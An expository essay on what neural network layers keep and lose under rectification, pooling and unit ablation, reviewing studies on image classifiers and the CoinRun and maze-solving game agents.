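The frozen readout adds up the eight directions, each multiplied by half its unit's activation, and recovers every input exactly while all eight units are present. Without the 0° unit, the same weights turn (3, 1) into (1.5, 1). A refitted linear decoder would still recover (3, 1) from the remaining opposite pairs.

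### When a rectified layer loses nothing

A layer is injective if two different inputs never produce the same output. Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020) show in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* that a layer without added constants is injective if and only if, for every possible input, the weight vectors of the units whose weighted sum is zero or above span the input space. This means that every direction in the input space is some combination of those vectors.

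As in the circle example, if the active units span the space, their values give enough equations to solve for the input. If they don't, some direction affects none of them. *Injectivity of ReLU layers* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2024) proves that a small enough step in that direction changes none of the active units and switches on none of the silent ones, so the output stays exactly the same.

It follows that a layer needs at least 2*n* units to preserve *n* input numbers. If no unit is exactly at zero before rectification, flipping the input's sign silences every active unit and activates every silent one. Both groups must span the input space, so each needs at least *n* units. Puthawala and colleagues also prove that a layer with exactly 2*n* units can be injective only if the units form *n* opposite pairs, though the two members of a pair may differ in scale. An injective layer of this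 size preserves the whole input, but deleting any one unit would leave too few to do so.

A ReLU can be seen as a zero ablation that silences a different set of units for each input. If the layer is injective, its input can be recovered from its output even though the ReLU silences about half the units at a time, whichever units those are. For the input to stay recoverable when an experimenter ablates units too, the layer needs more units than injectivity requires.

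A layer with random weights needs more than 2*n* units to be injective, where *n* is the number of input numbers. Puthawala and colleagues show that when the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the chance that a large layer is injective goes to 1 if it has at least 10.5 units per input number and to 0 if it has 3.3 or fewer. Injectivity fails because an input that points away from the average weight vector silences most of the layer. They tested a layer with 2.1 units per input number, which earlier work had suggested was enough, on images of handwritten digits. The layer was invertible at the digits they chose, but as they blended the digits towards such an input, they reached images that activated fewer than *n* units. Each of these images shared its output with infinitely many others. Reconstructions from noisy outputs were also worse for these images.

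Trained convolutional networks often fall far short of the condition. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports that the share of nonzero activations in VGGNet, another image classifier, fell from 49 percent in the first convolutional layer to 7 percent in the last. The second-to-last convolutional layer has 512 input channels and 512 output channels, and about 21 percent of its output values are nonzero. That gives roughly one equation for every five unknowns, so some changes to the layer's input must leave its output unchanged.

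This need not cause a loss of information, because the condition covers every conceivable input and a real layer receives only some of them. For example, inputs that have already passed a ReLU are never negative, so a layer that copied each one to its own unit would lose nothing with only *n* units. Haider and colleagues work out the condition for restricted ranges of inputs and include each unit's threshold, the level its weighted sum must reach before it responds. Lowering a threshold or narrowing the range never breaks the condition. For a given layer and range of data, they can estimate numerically how high the thresholds can go before information may be lost.

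The other reason is that a layer needs much less information to carry a feature than to carry the whole input. In the four-unit layer, deleting the −*x*₁ unit leaves the layer unable to distinguish *x*₁ = −2 from *x*₁ = −50. The feature "*x*₁ is above zero" survives because it doesn't depend on that distinction, but the feature "*x*₁ is below −10" does and is lost. So if a layer is no longer injective, it has lost some information about the input, but an experimenter still has to check whether that includes the feature.

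### Recoverable but fragile

Injectivity is a yes-or-no property, and a layer can have it while squeezing very different inputs into almost the same output. The standard measure of this is the lower Lipschitz bound, a number *A* such that

‖Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x*′)‖ ≥ *A*‖*x* − *x*′‖

for all inputs *x* and *x*′, where Φ is the layer and ‖·‖ is ordinary distance. If *A* is above zero, the layer is injective. Two inputs whose outputs differ by 0.1 can be at most 0.1/*A* apart, which is 0.2 if *A* is 0.5 and 10 if *A* is 0.01. With a small *A*, a little noise in the activations becomes a large error in the recovered input.

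Leaky ReLU, a variant that multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of zeroing them, can preserve information that a little noise then hides. With a slope of 0.01, it turns −2 into −0.02 and −5 into −0.05. Without noise, the original values can be recovered exactly, but noise of 0.05 in the activation is enough to hide the difference between them. Puthawala and colleagues note that such layers are always injective if the weights span the input space, but may be unstable when the slope is near zero. Near-parallel units have the same problem. Two active units whose directions are 5° apart determine both coordinates of a two-number input, but an error of 0.1 in one activation shifts the estimate by more than 1.

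Bruna, Szlam and LeCun (2013), in *Signal recovery from Pooling Representations*, computed such bounds for rectified layers and for layers with pooling. For rectification alone, their bound is the smallest factor by which a set of active units can scale a vector's length, counting only sets that some input activates. This bound is too optimistic. For the pair ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*), it gives *A* = 1, but the inputs 3 and −2 are 5 apart and their outputs (3, 0) and (0, 2) are only about 3.6 apart. The true bound for the pair is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Puthawala and colleagues point out the general problem and prove a safe bound, which divides the smallest factor by √(2*m*) for a layer of *m* units and gives 0.5 for the pair. The correction changes how much noise a layer tolerates, but stability still depends on the worst set of active units.

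### What spatial pooling keeps and loses

Convolutional networks usually follow rectification with spatial pooling, which discards more information. The table shows what the three common kinds of pooling do to one channel at four positions. Some rows contain negative values, which can occur if the network pools before rectifying.

| Channel values | Mean | Maximum | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
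| 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, −2, 0, 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 2, 0, −2 | 0 | 2 | 2.8 |

All three pooling methods lose position, since the first two rows give identical results. L2 pooling also gives the same result for 2 and −2. The maximum ignores negative values as long as one value is zero or above. The mean keeps the sign of the total, but a strong positive and a strong negative response can cancel, so the last row gives the same result as an empty strip.

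After a ReLU, no values are negative, so nothing cancels, and max, mean and L2 pooling each give zero only when the channel is zero at every position. All three therefore preserve whether a feature is present, but they measure its amount differently. Max pooling gives the strongest response, mean pooling gives the total divided by the number of positions, and L2 pooling falls between the two.

Losing position information doesn't stop an agent from detecting that a buzzsaw is in view. But to jump over the buzzsaw, the agent needs to know where it is, and must get that information from elsewhere. Other channels may provide it, because they respond to the same object with slightly different filters. Bruna and colleagues describe this as throwing away the "where" and recovering it from enough redundant versions of the "what".

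Their theorems establish how much redundancy is enough to recover a layer's input. They divide the layer's units into groups, which may be one filter at several positions, and keep a single pooled number per group. Without rectification, an input and its negative give the same pooled numbers, so at best one can recover the input up to its sign. With random filters and *N* input numbers, this takes at most 4*N* groups for maximum pooling or mean pooling (the mean of absolute values), and at most 2*N* − 1 for L2 pooling. Group size affects how stable the recovery is, but not whether it is possible. Rectifying before pooling removes the sign ambiguity. Their formulas also suggest that it makes recovery more stable, but for L2 pooling they could show this only for groups of two, and they did not analyze random filters with rectification.

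They also tried to recover real images from pooled values. The method starts from a guess, computes each group's outputs for it, rescales them to match the group's recorded pooled value, finds the input that best fits the rescaled outputs, and repeats. For the first guess, they used the ten training images with the most similar pooled values. On handwritten digits, compressed to 100 numbers each, the method recovered the input exactly from 130 pooled values. On 16-by-16 patches of photographs, 330 pooled values gave a match of 0.97, where 1 means that the recovered patch points in exactly the right direction. With the same numbers of pooled values, PhaseLift, an established method that uses no training images, scored 0.48 on the digits and 0.39 on the patches.

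Both successes used fewer values than the theorems require, which would be 199 for the digits and 511 for the patches even with L2 pooling. I think knowing what digits and photographs look like helped. That is encouraging for recovery in general, since real networks also process only realistic images. It is weaker evidence about what a trained network does, because the recovery used an iterative search with access to a training set, while a later layer has only one weighted sum and a nonlinearity. The comparison between kinds of pooling is more useful here. Mean, maximum and L2 pooling were about equally hard to undo. Rectification made recovery easier from random starting guesses, but sometimes made it harder from the better guesses, which Bruna and colleagues attribute to their algorithm.

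In a large trained network, position can hold much of the information. Gilbert and colleagues reconstructed images from VGGNet with a decoder that had access to the switches, which record the position of each maximum. When they fed this decoder random numbers instead of activations, rough object shapes still appeared, which they credit to the switches alone. They also tried to rebuild VGGNet's pooled activations without the switches, using a single pass through the next layer's filters and back. The error was between 0.90 and 1.05 times the size of the activations, compared with 1.41 for random numbers. This simple inverse therefore recovers some information, but far less than the existence of an inverse might suggest.

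### Rectification as an intervention

An experimenter can also rectify values that the trained network left negative to test whether the network uses them, as one key-collecting game agent does. The result falls into one of three cases, depending on what else is in the layer.

Suppose first that one channel alone carries a signed quantity, such as how far an obstacle is to the right, with negative values for the left. Rectifying the channel turns both −2 and −5 into 0. The layer no longer carries how far left an obstacle is, so no change to the later weights can recover it.

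Suppose instead that a second channel carries the same quantity with the opposite sign, and the next layer takes half the difference of the two. For an obstacle at −2, the channels hold −2 and 2, and the readout is (−2 − 2)/2 = −2. After the experimenter rectifies both channels, they hold 0 and 2, and the readout is −1. Every other readout value is also halved. The rectified channels still carry all the information, and a later layer that compares the readout with zero behaves as before. But a layer that responds only when the readout is below −1.5 misses the obstacle at −2. If behaviour changes in this experiment, the negative values mattered to the readout, but the layer could still represent the obstacle without them.

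In the third case, the units are redundant, but rectification still destroys information. Three units respond to a two-number input along directions 120° apart, and their outputs can be negative. Any two of them determine the input, so a refitted decoder could still recover it with any one unit silenced. But an input that points along one of the three directions makes the other two units negative, and rectification sets them to zero. Only one unit is then active, and small sideways changes to the input no longer affect the output. A layer can therefore lose information under rectification even if silencing any single unit loses none. The four-unit layer keeps all its information after rectification, but then loses some if any unit is silenced.

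Averages over a whole dataset can hide the effects of rectification, because the channel doesn't change on inputs where it was already positive. It is better to score the network separately on inputs where the channel was negative, and compare it with a decoder refitted to the rectified values on those same inputs. If the decoder succeeds and the network fails, the problem lies in the network's trained weights. That would also explain why a further nonlinear layer can sometimes restore what an experimenter has erased along a single direction.

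## What survives when units are removed from image networks

Averaging over a whole dataset can also hide the effects of ablation. In 2018, two research groups silenced single units in image classifiers and reached seemingly opposite conclusions about selective units, largely because one group only averaged over all classes while the other also looked at each class separately.

### Selective units and overall performance

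Morcos and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier: a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (ten classes), and the 50-layer ResNet-50 on ImageNet (a thousand classes). They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the loss on test images rose. The loss, which training minimises, is higher when the network gives the right class a lower probability. They compared this rise with the unit's class selectivity, the measure on which a unit scores 1 if it responds to only one class.

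If the network relied mainly on selective units, silencing a unit would do more harm the more selective it was. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and harm was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so silencing more selective channels tended to do less harm. Almost all of that negative correlation came from early layers, and in later layers selectivity and harm were unrelated. On ImageNet, silencing highly selective channels did no more harm than silencing unselective ones. The results were similar when mutual information was used instead of selectivity, which matters because mutual information also counts small amounts of information about many classes.

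Morcos and colleagues also silenced growing numbers of units in random order. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. Of 200 networks trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, the five that generalised best withstood silencing better than the five that generalised worst. Batch normalization, a training technique that rescales each unit's activity to a standard mean and spread, made networks more robust to silencing and their channels less selective. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that studying such units to explain networks may mislead researchers.

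These experiments test behaviour averaged over all the images, so they don't show whether a layer still carries information about a class after the ablation. Morcos and colleagues caution that they measured selectivity for classes, not features, so the result may not hold for a channel that detects buzzsaws or beds.

### Damage to single classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, which has 365 scene classes. They silenced one channel at a time and measured the accuracy for each class. One channel in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responds to beds. Silencing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

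Both numbers can be right because there are so many classes. The validation set has 200 images for each of 365 classes, or 73,000 in total, so a drop of 0.2 points means a net loss of about 146 correct answers. Youth hostels account for 46 of these and bedrooms for 30. Even if removing a unit made the network misclassify every image in one class, that would lower overall accuracy by at most 1/365, or 0.27 points.

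Other channels gave similar results to the bed channel. In the three layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, removing any one channel changed overall accuracy by less than one point. But more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer each lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points when removed. Removing one of them, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

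Like Morcos and colleagues, they found that silencing more selective channels reduced overall accuracy less. However, it reduced accuracy more on whichever class was hurt most. A selective channel is already near zero on most images, so silencing it has little effect on them. Suppose a classifier has 100 equally common classes. Silencing a unit that responds to only one class might lower accuracy on that class by 30 points but overall accuracy by only 0.3 points. Silencing a unit that responds to every class might lower accuracy on each class by 1 point, and therefore overall accuracy by 1 point.

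Averaging is a weaker explanation when there are only ten classes. On CIFAR-10, if removing a channel lowered accuracy on its class by 23 points, overall accuracy would fall by 2.3 points, which should be easy to detect. The negative correlation there suggests that removing selective channels did less damage to their own classes than removing the bed channel did to its class. One possible reason is batch normalization, which Morcos and colleagues used in their convolutional networks. When Zhou and colleagues added it to AlexNet, removing a single channel did less damage to the class it affected most.

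The worst-hit class is also a noisy measure, because the largest of 365 changes will be sizeable even if they are all due to chance. Suppose silencing a useless channel flips 10 of the 200 answers in each class, and each flip is equally likely to help or hurt. The net change per class would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, and the worst of the 365 classes would typically lose about 5 points. A loss of 23 points is therefore clearly more than chance, but a loss of 10 would need to be checked against a control.

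As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions from a layer's activation space instead of single channels. They rotated the space at random, zeroed one of the new axes, and rotated back. Each direction removed this way mixes many channels, and the damage to the worst-hit class is subject to the same chance effects as when a single channel is removed. Removing real channels damaged the worst-hit class more than removing random directions did, so the network does concentrate some information about classes in single channels.

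A scene class depends heavily on a small group of channels rather than on a single one. For each class, channels were silenced one after another, starting with the one that lowered that class's accuracy most and choosing each later channel the same way. Silencing five channels lowered accuracy by about 28 points for the average class, and silencing ten lowered it by more than 40. Silencing the same number of random channels had a negligible effect, because a random ablation will usually miss most of the group.

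Training can change how many units a class depends on. Applying dropout to half of the channels in the last convolutional layer made every channel there much less important to the class most harmed by its removal, and lowered the network's accuracy by 2 percent. Channels in the layer before it became more important, so some of the reliance on individual channels had moved one layer back.

A channel's responses also help predict the effect of silencing it. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which of the 365 classes would lose the most accuracy when a given channel was silenced, based on how well the channel's activity matched labelled visual concepts. The classifier was right 38.67 percent of the time on networks that had started from different random weights. This success rate would be hard to explain if selective channels played no part in the network's decisions.

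But none of this shows that the layer no longer carries information about beds. The network may keep most of its accuracy on bedrooms because other channels detect beds, or because windows and wardrobes also indicate a bedroom, and we cannot tell which from class accuracy.

### Larger ablations and retraining

Removing a single unit can do far more damage in a narrow layer. In the digit network of Meyes and colleagues, whose first hidden layer has 20 units, the worst ablation lowered accuracy by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, by about 30 on 6 and 8, and by less than 10 on the others. Silencing another unit lowered accuracy almost only on the digit 1. A third ablation lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7, presumably because the unit had been pushing some 5s towards other digits. A small change in average accuracy can therefore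 hide gains on some classes as well as losses on others.

Meyes and colleagues also removed groups of filters from VGG-19, a much larger network trained on ImageNet. Each group contained up to a quarter of a layer's filters, chosen because their weights were similar. This should test redundancy harder than a random choice would, since similar filters are the most likely to substitute for one another. The damage depended strongly on the layer. Two of the deeper layers were the most sensitive, but in a layer between them, removing 25 percent of the filters did hardly more damage than removing 10 percent. Meyes and colleagues suggest that other filters or layers duplicate that layer's features. The network may also make little use of those features.

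They then froze the layers above the damaged one and let the deeper layers adapt. With a quarter of the filters removed, one pass through the training images restored top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the network's five best guesses) to within a point of its original level. After repeated rounds of damage and retraining had left only about 20 percent of a layer's filters, accuracy still recovered to within 4 points.

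The result suggests that a fifth of the filters can carry nearly all of the information the task needs, though this is less certain if the surviving filters changed during retraining. It is not evidence that the later layers used these filters well before retraining, because retraining refits those layers to decode the filters that remain.

In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) examined the internals of networks with silenced units, without retraining them. They trained three copies of a network with three convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, one each on handwritten digits, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. Silencing smaller fractions of a layer changed accuracy only slightly, so they silenced half of the units. In one such ablation in the first layer of the character network, accuracy fell by 30.9 percentage points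 for the most affected class and 0.4 points for the least affected.

The researchers checked whether the later layers still separated the classes. They compressed each layer's activations to two dimensions and counted how many of each image's six nearest neighbours belonged to the same class. The share of same-class neighbours hardly changed until the output layer, where the misclassified images no longer fell into separate clusters. The researchers conclude that the strongest differences between classes survived and subtler ones did not. This fits with a layer keeping information that the frozen readout does not use.

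However, the neighbour score is also an average over all the images. The worst-hit class makes up about a tenth of the images and lost 30.9 percent of its correct answers, which is about 3 percent of the whole dataset. Even if all of those images had moved into the wrong clusters, the overall score would have changed only slightly. Scoring a decoder on that class alone would be a much better test.

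### Spare units in wider networks

Casper and colleagues measured how the number of dispensable units changes with a network's width. They trained ResNet18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, and AlexNet and ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, at widths ranging from a quarter of the standard size to as much as four times it. They counted two kinds of unit:

- Removable units are those that an experimenter can zero at random while the network still gives at least 80 percent of the test images the same label as before.
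- Redundant units are those left over after counting how many weighted combinations of units it takes to explain 95 percent of the variance in a layer's activity.

The first count concerns behaviour. The second concerns information, and it requires no ablation at all.

On ImageNet, doubling the width multiplied the number of removable units by 3.15 to 3.86, depending on the network. Four doublings, from a quarter of the standard width to four times the standard width, give 16 times as many units. At 3.15 per doubling, the number of removable units would grow about 98-fold, so their share of the network would be about six times as large. The number of redundant units grew roughly in proportion to the size of the network, by a factor of 1.79 to 2.20 per doubling.

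So a harmless ablation is weaker evidence about a unit in a wide network than in a narrow one. The wider the network, the more likely it is that a randomly chosen unit can be removed without harm, whatever the unit responds to. This tolerance doesn't show that the network has learned anything general, because the number of removable units also grew faster than width in AlexNets trained on random labels. That result is compatible with the finding that memorising networks are more fragile, since Morcos and colleagues compared networks of the same size.

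Both counts have limitations. To test for removable units in convolutional layers, Casper and colleagues zeroed single positions in a channel, so the same filter went on working at other positions. Zhou and colleagues zeroed whole channels, which is a harsher intervention. The count of redundant units ignores 5 percent of the variance, and rare features produce very little variance. A channel that is 1 on one image in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a variance of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a channel that is 1 on half of the images. A layer could therefore lose its only buzzsaw channel and still keep 95 percent of its variance.

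### Units that a decoder reads well

Researchers sometimes assume that the units from which a decoder can best read a class are also the units the network uses to recognise it. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested this in AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet. For each class and layer, they sorted the units into a grid of 16 equal-sized groups, based on how much more strongly each unit responded to that class than to others and how active it was overall. They fitted a linear decoder to each group. Separately, they zeroed each group and counted how many places the right class fell in the network's ranking of all classes.

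The decoders identified a class best from units that responded much more to it than to other classes, and from units that responded much less. Yet zeroing the units that responded much less did not affect how well the network identified the class. Zeroing units that were both highly selective for the class and highly active did the most damage. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, this lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking of classes, but "junco", a small bird, never fell by more than 60 places in any layer. Other groups also mattered in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, though the tests of every network except AlexNet used only eight classes.

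Hayne and colleagues conclude that decoding and ablation identify sets of units that only partly overlap. This is a useful warning against treating a decoder's success as evidence that the network uses the units it reads. But zeroing is a poor test of the units that respond less to a class, because they may already be close to zero on pictures of that class.

Such a unit can still matter by preventing false alarms, like the grey-object channel that the buzzsaw readout subtracts. Hayne and colleagues averaged the fall in rank only over pictures of the class being tested, so they would have missed false alarms on pictures of other classes.

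### Location in networks trained to recognise objects

Neuroscientists have found cells in and around the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place (place cells), faces a particular direction (head-direction cells) or is near a wall (border cells). Many researchers think these cells are the basis of an animal's sense of location. Luo, Mok and Love (2024) argue in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* that such cells may be a by-product of any sufficiently complex network, and that location can be decoded without them.

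Researchers moved a virtual animal around a square area in a simulated laboratory, recording views in 24 directions at each of 289 locations. They fed the resulting 6,936 views to VGG-16, a network trained only to recognise objects, and fitted linear decoders to its activations to predict the animal's location, its heading and its distance from the nearest wall. They tested the decoders on locations that had not been used to fit them.

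Luo and colleagues express the error in location as a fraction of the area's width, so an error of 0.05 would be a tenth of a unit in an area two units wide. Always guessing the centre would give an average error of about 0.4. The decoders did substantially better than either this or random guessing, even when they were fitted on only 30 percent of the locations. The same was true for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which does most of its processing without convolution, and for all three networks with untrained, random weights.

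Many units met the usual criteria for place, head-direction or border cells, and most responded to a mixture of these properties. Luo and colleagues ranked the units by how strongly they met each criterion, excluded a growing share from the top of the ranking, and fitted a new decoder to the rest each time. Excluding even a large proportion had minimal effect on the decoder's error, and excluding the same number at random had a similar effect. The units that looked most spatial were therefore no more important to the decoder than any others.

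This experiment tests only whether the information remains in the layer. Luo and colleagues refitted the decoder after every exclusion, and the object classifier has no location readout that they could have kept fixed instead. The result therefore can't show that a navigating system would still find its way without its place cells.

The information was also unlikely to disappear, because a position and a heading amount to three numbers, while the layers they are decoded from have thousands of units. Many of these units are spatially tuned, so excluding the top-ranked ones still leaves plenty of tuned units. In the convolutional layers, the decoder treats each position in a channel as a separate unit, so excluding one position leaves the same filter at neighbouring positions, where it responds to much the same parts of the scene.

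The journal eLife rated the findings as important and the evidence for them as incomplete. The three reviewers of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* raised several objections:

- The walls of the virtual area have distinctive patterns, which may make location unusually easy to decode. In a dark room the model would have nothing to work with, whereas many of the brain's spatial cells keep responding.
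- The criteria for spatial cells were looser than those used for recordings from the brain. Most of the tuned units also depended on the direction of view, and relatively few responded to a place regardless of direction.
- Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations, are missing from the analysis.
- Decoding position from a large number of weakly tuned units is not a strong test. One reviewer wanted the network to perform a navigation task, with the tuned units lesioned.

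In their provisional response, Luo and colleagues say they offer the networks as a null hypothesis, not as a model of the brain. They argue that before researchers claim a special role for a type of cell, they should check whether a network with no spatial purpose contains the same type. They defend linear decoding as a standard way to measure what information a population of neurons carries. They also planned to repeat the experiment with blurred images and in other environments.

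The null hypothesis is a good one, and the results with untrained networks make it hard to dismiss. But it supports only the claim that a unit's tuning to location is not enough to show that the unit is special, which is narrower than calling the unit "superfluous". Whether an animal or an agent relies on the unit is a separate question, and the reviewer's proposed lesion experiment is the right way to answer it.

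### Ranking units by contribution

Luo and colleagues also ranked units by the size of their decoder coefficients, the weights the decoder applies to each unit's activity. Excluding the top-ranked units impaired decoding considerably more than excluding the best place cells, though decoding remained possible after many exclusions. This suggests that ranking units by their contribution to the output predicts the effect of an ablation better than ranking them by their activity.

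In the last layer of a classifier, a unit's contribution to the score for a class is its activation multiplied by its weight into that score. Suppose three units feed the score for bedrooms:

| Unit | Activity: bedrooms | Activity: other scenes | Weight | Contribution: bedrooms | Contribution: other scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 | −4 |

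Unit A is the most active unit on bedrooms and responds to nothing else, but zeroing it lowers the bedroom score by only 0.4. Zeroing unit B, which is barely selective, lowers it by 3. At this stage of the network, a unit's contribution exactly predicts how zeroing it changes the score, because zeroing deletes that term.

A ranking based only on pictures of bedrooms would still be misleading. It would put unit C last because C contributes nothing when a bedroom is in view, yet C does the most to separate bedrooms from other scenes. With all three units, the score is 3.4 for bedrooms and −2 for other scenes, a gap of 5.4. The gap falls to 5 without A, 4.4 without B, and 1.4 without C.

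The experiments on image networks give some indirect support to measuring a unit's contribution as its activation multiplied by its outgoing weight. Hayne and colleagues predicted ablation damage better from selectivity and activity together than from selectivity alone, and activity is one of the two factors in that product. Of the attributes Zhou and colleagues tested in AlexNet, only the total size of a channel's own filter weights was associated with greater damage both overall and to the worst-hit class. However, those weights apply to the channel's input from the previous layer, so they are only a rough guide to how strongly later layers use the channel. None of these studies compared the full product with the results of ablation.

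In earlier layers the prediction is only approximate. The weight is usually replaced by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes for very small changes in the unit. Multiplying the gradient by the activation assumes that this rate stays the same as the activation falls to zero, and a ReLU can break that assumption. In the bar detector with a threshold of 4.5, the bar unit's output is 1.5 and the rising-edge channel contributes 2. The predicted drop is therefore 2, but the actual drop is 1.5 because the output can't go below zero.

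Contributions also don't measure how much signal the network can lose before its behavior changes. With the original threshold of 3, an edge channel's contribution correctly predicts how far the bar unit's output falls when that channel is removed, but the agent still jumps.

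## What survives when channels are removed from game-playing agents

In a game, experimenters can delete one kind of object from every scene and leave the rest unchanged, which is difficult with photographs. They can then compare the effect of deleting the object with the effect of an ablation. If silencing the buzzsaw channel harms the agent's performance less than making the buzzsaws invisible does, the network is probably still getting information about buzzsaws from other channels.

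Reinforcement learning trains game-playing agents by trial and error. The agent acts and sometimes receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to rewards more likely. The network's main output is its policy, which gives a probability for each possible action. The agent picks its next move at random according to these probabilities.

### The buzzsaw channel in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent must reach a coin at the end of each level without touching buzzsaws, enemies or lava. The game generates its levels at random, so the agent can't rely on a memorised route. The network has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. It receives one small image at a time and outputs a policy and a value estimate, which is roughly the chance that the agent will finish the level.

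The researchers who trained the agent looked for recognisable features in the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels. For a few thousand images, they calculated how much each activation contributed to the value estimate. They then searched for a few weighted combinations of channels that account for most of these contributions, and one of the combinations responded to buzzsaws. If *v* is the list of its 32 weights, the edit multiplies the next layer's weights by

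*P* = *I* − *vv*ᵀ/‖*v*‖²

where *I* leaves everything as it is and the second term subtracts whatever lies along *v*. In this network, *v* was close to a single channel. If it were exactly the second channel, *P* would turn the second activation at each position into zero and leave the other 31 alone. The edit is therefore almost the same as zeroing the buzzsaw channel in every frame of the game.

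The researchers tested each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it had collided with when it failed.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Unedited, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

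The buzzsaw edit did not make the agent worse at avoiding enemies, so it was well targeted. But it increased buzzsaw failures by only 12.39 percentage points, 39 percent of the 31.83-point increase caused by making the buzzsaws invisible. The edited agent still succeeded in roughly six out of ten levels where seeing the buzzsaws decides the outcome. The researchers briefly tried repeating the edit but could not get past about 50 percent without harming the agent's other abilities.

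Whatever the later layers still received about buzzsaws must have come through the third layer, almost entirely in the other 31 channels. The agent has no memory, so it can't have remembered a buzzsaw from an earlier frame. The network also has no skip connections, which would let information bypass a layer.

One candidate appears in the researchers' catalogue of that layer, which lists 16 combinations of channels, labelled according to the image patches that activate each one most. One label is "Buzzsaw obstacle" and another is "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The second combination would be an unreliable buzzsaw detector alone, but the next layer could correct it by subtracting channels that respond only to platforms, and the catalogue lists several of those. This would also explain why further editing harmed the agent, because removing the mixed detector would take away information about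 platforms that the agent needs to land its jumps.

The way the researchers chose the channel could also have left a buzzsaw detector in place. They ranked channels by their effect on the value estimate, whereas dodging depends on the policy. A channel that helps time the jump but hardly changes the estimated chance of success would rank low.

The layout of the level can't explain the difference between failure rates of 12.76 and 32.20 percent. Buzzsaws may tend to appear in certain kinds of places, but the agent facing invisible buzzsaws could see the same layouts, so its failure rate already reflects any such clues. It is harder to rule out that the edit changed the agent's habits. An edited agent that jumped more often would clear some buzzsaws without detecting them. Running the edited agent on levels with invisible buzzsaws would test this, since it should also fail about 32 percent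 of the time if its habits are unchanged.

The enemy edit is harder to interpret. Collisions with left-moving enemies rose from 0.16 to 4.69 percent, but without a test on invisible enemies, we cannot tell how close this is to complete blindness. Collisions with right-moving enemies also rose. Enemies in CoinRun can turn around, so some of these may have been moving left when the agent failed to react to them.

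### The cheese channels of a maze agent

The agent in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* learned to find cheese that was always within a five-by-five area in the top-right corner of the maze. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent reached it in about 71 percent of the mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. In many of the others, it went to the corner. Ablating cheese information may have no visible effect in a maze where the agent would have ignored the cheese anyway.

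A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. The researchers compared images of these grids with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels that seemed to track its location. They then replaced the activations of all 11 with those from another maze and checked the policy at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely action 40 percent of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11 percent of the time when it was in the same place.

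The comparison fits the idea that the 11 channels contribute mainly the cheese's location, but the 40 percent figure doesn't measure how much of the cheese information they carry. A junction has only a few exits, so the same move will often lead toward both the old and new cheese locations. Even a network that relied entirely on these channels would therefore often keep its first choice.

An appendix reports a weaker result. The researchers measured the average change in action probabilities at every open square of 30 mazes, using 11 other randomly chosen channels as a control.

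| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Replacing any 11 channels apparently changes the probabilities by a little over half a point. Subtracting this control effect leaves a change of 0.28 points for the cheese channels when the cheese is in the same place and 0.72 when it isn't. These changes are all small, probably because most squares in a maze are in corridors where the walls leave little choice. The random condition may also have been a weak test. According to the appendix, the procedure draws a separate maze for each channel, so the 11 channels could have indicated 11 different places, and a later layer that adds them up would get no clear location.

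The researchers also tried to steer the agent by writing a false cheese location into the channels. They removed the cheese, chose a target square, and took the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities for each step on the direct route there. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this mean averaged 0.647 when they raised one activation in a single cheese channel to 5.5, and 0.695 when they raised one activation in each of the 11 channels to 1. At these probabilities, the agent would be about twice as likely to follow a ten-step direct route with the 11-channel edit as with the single-channel edit.

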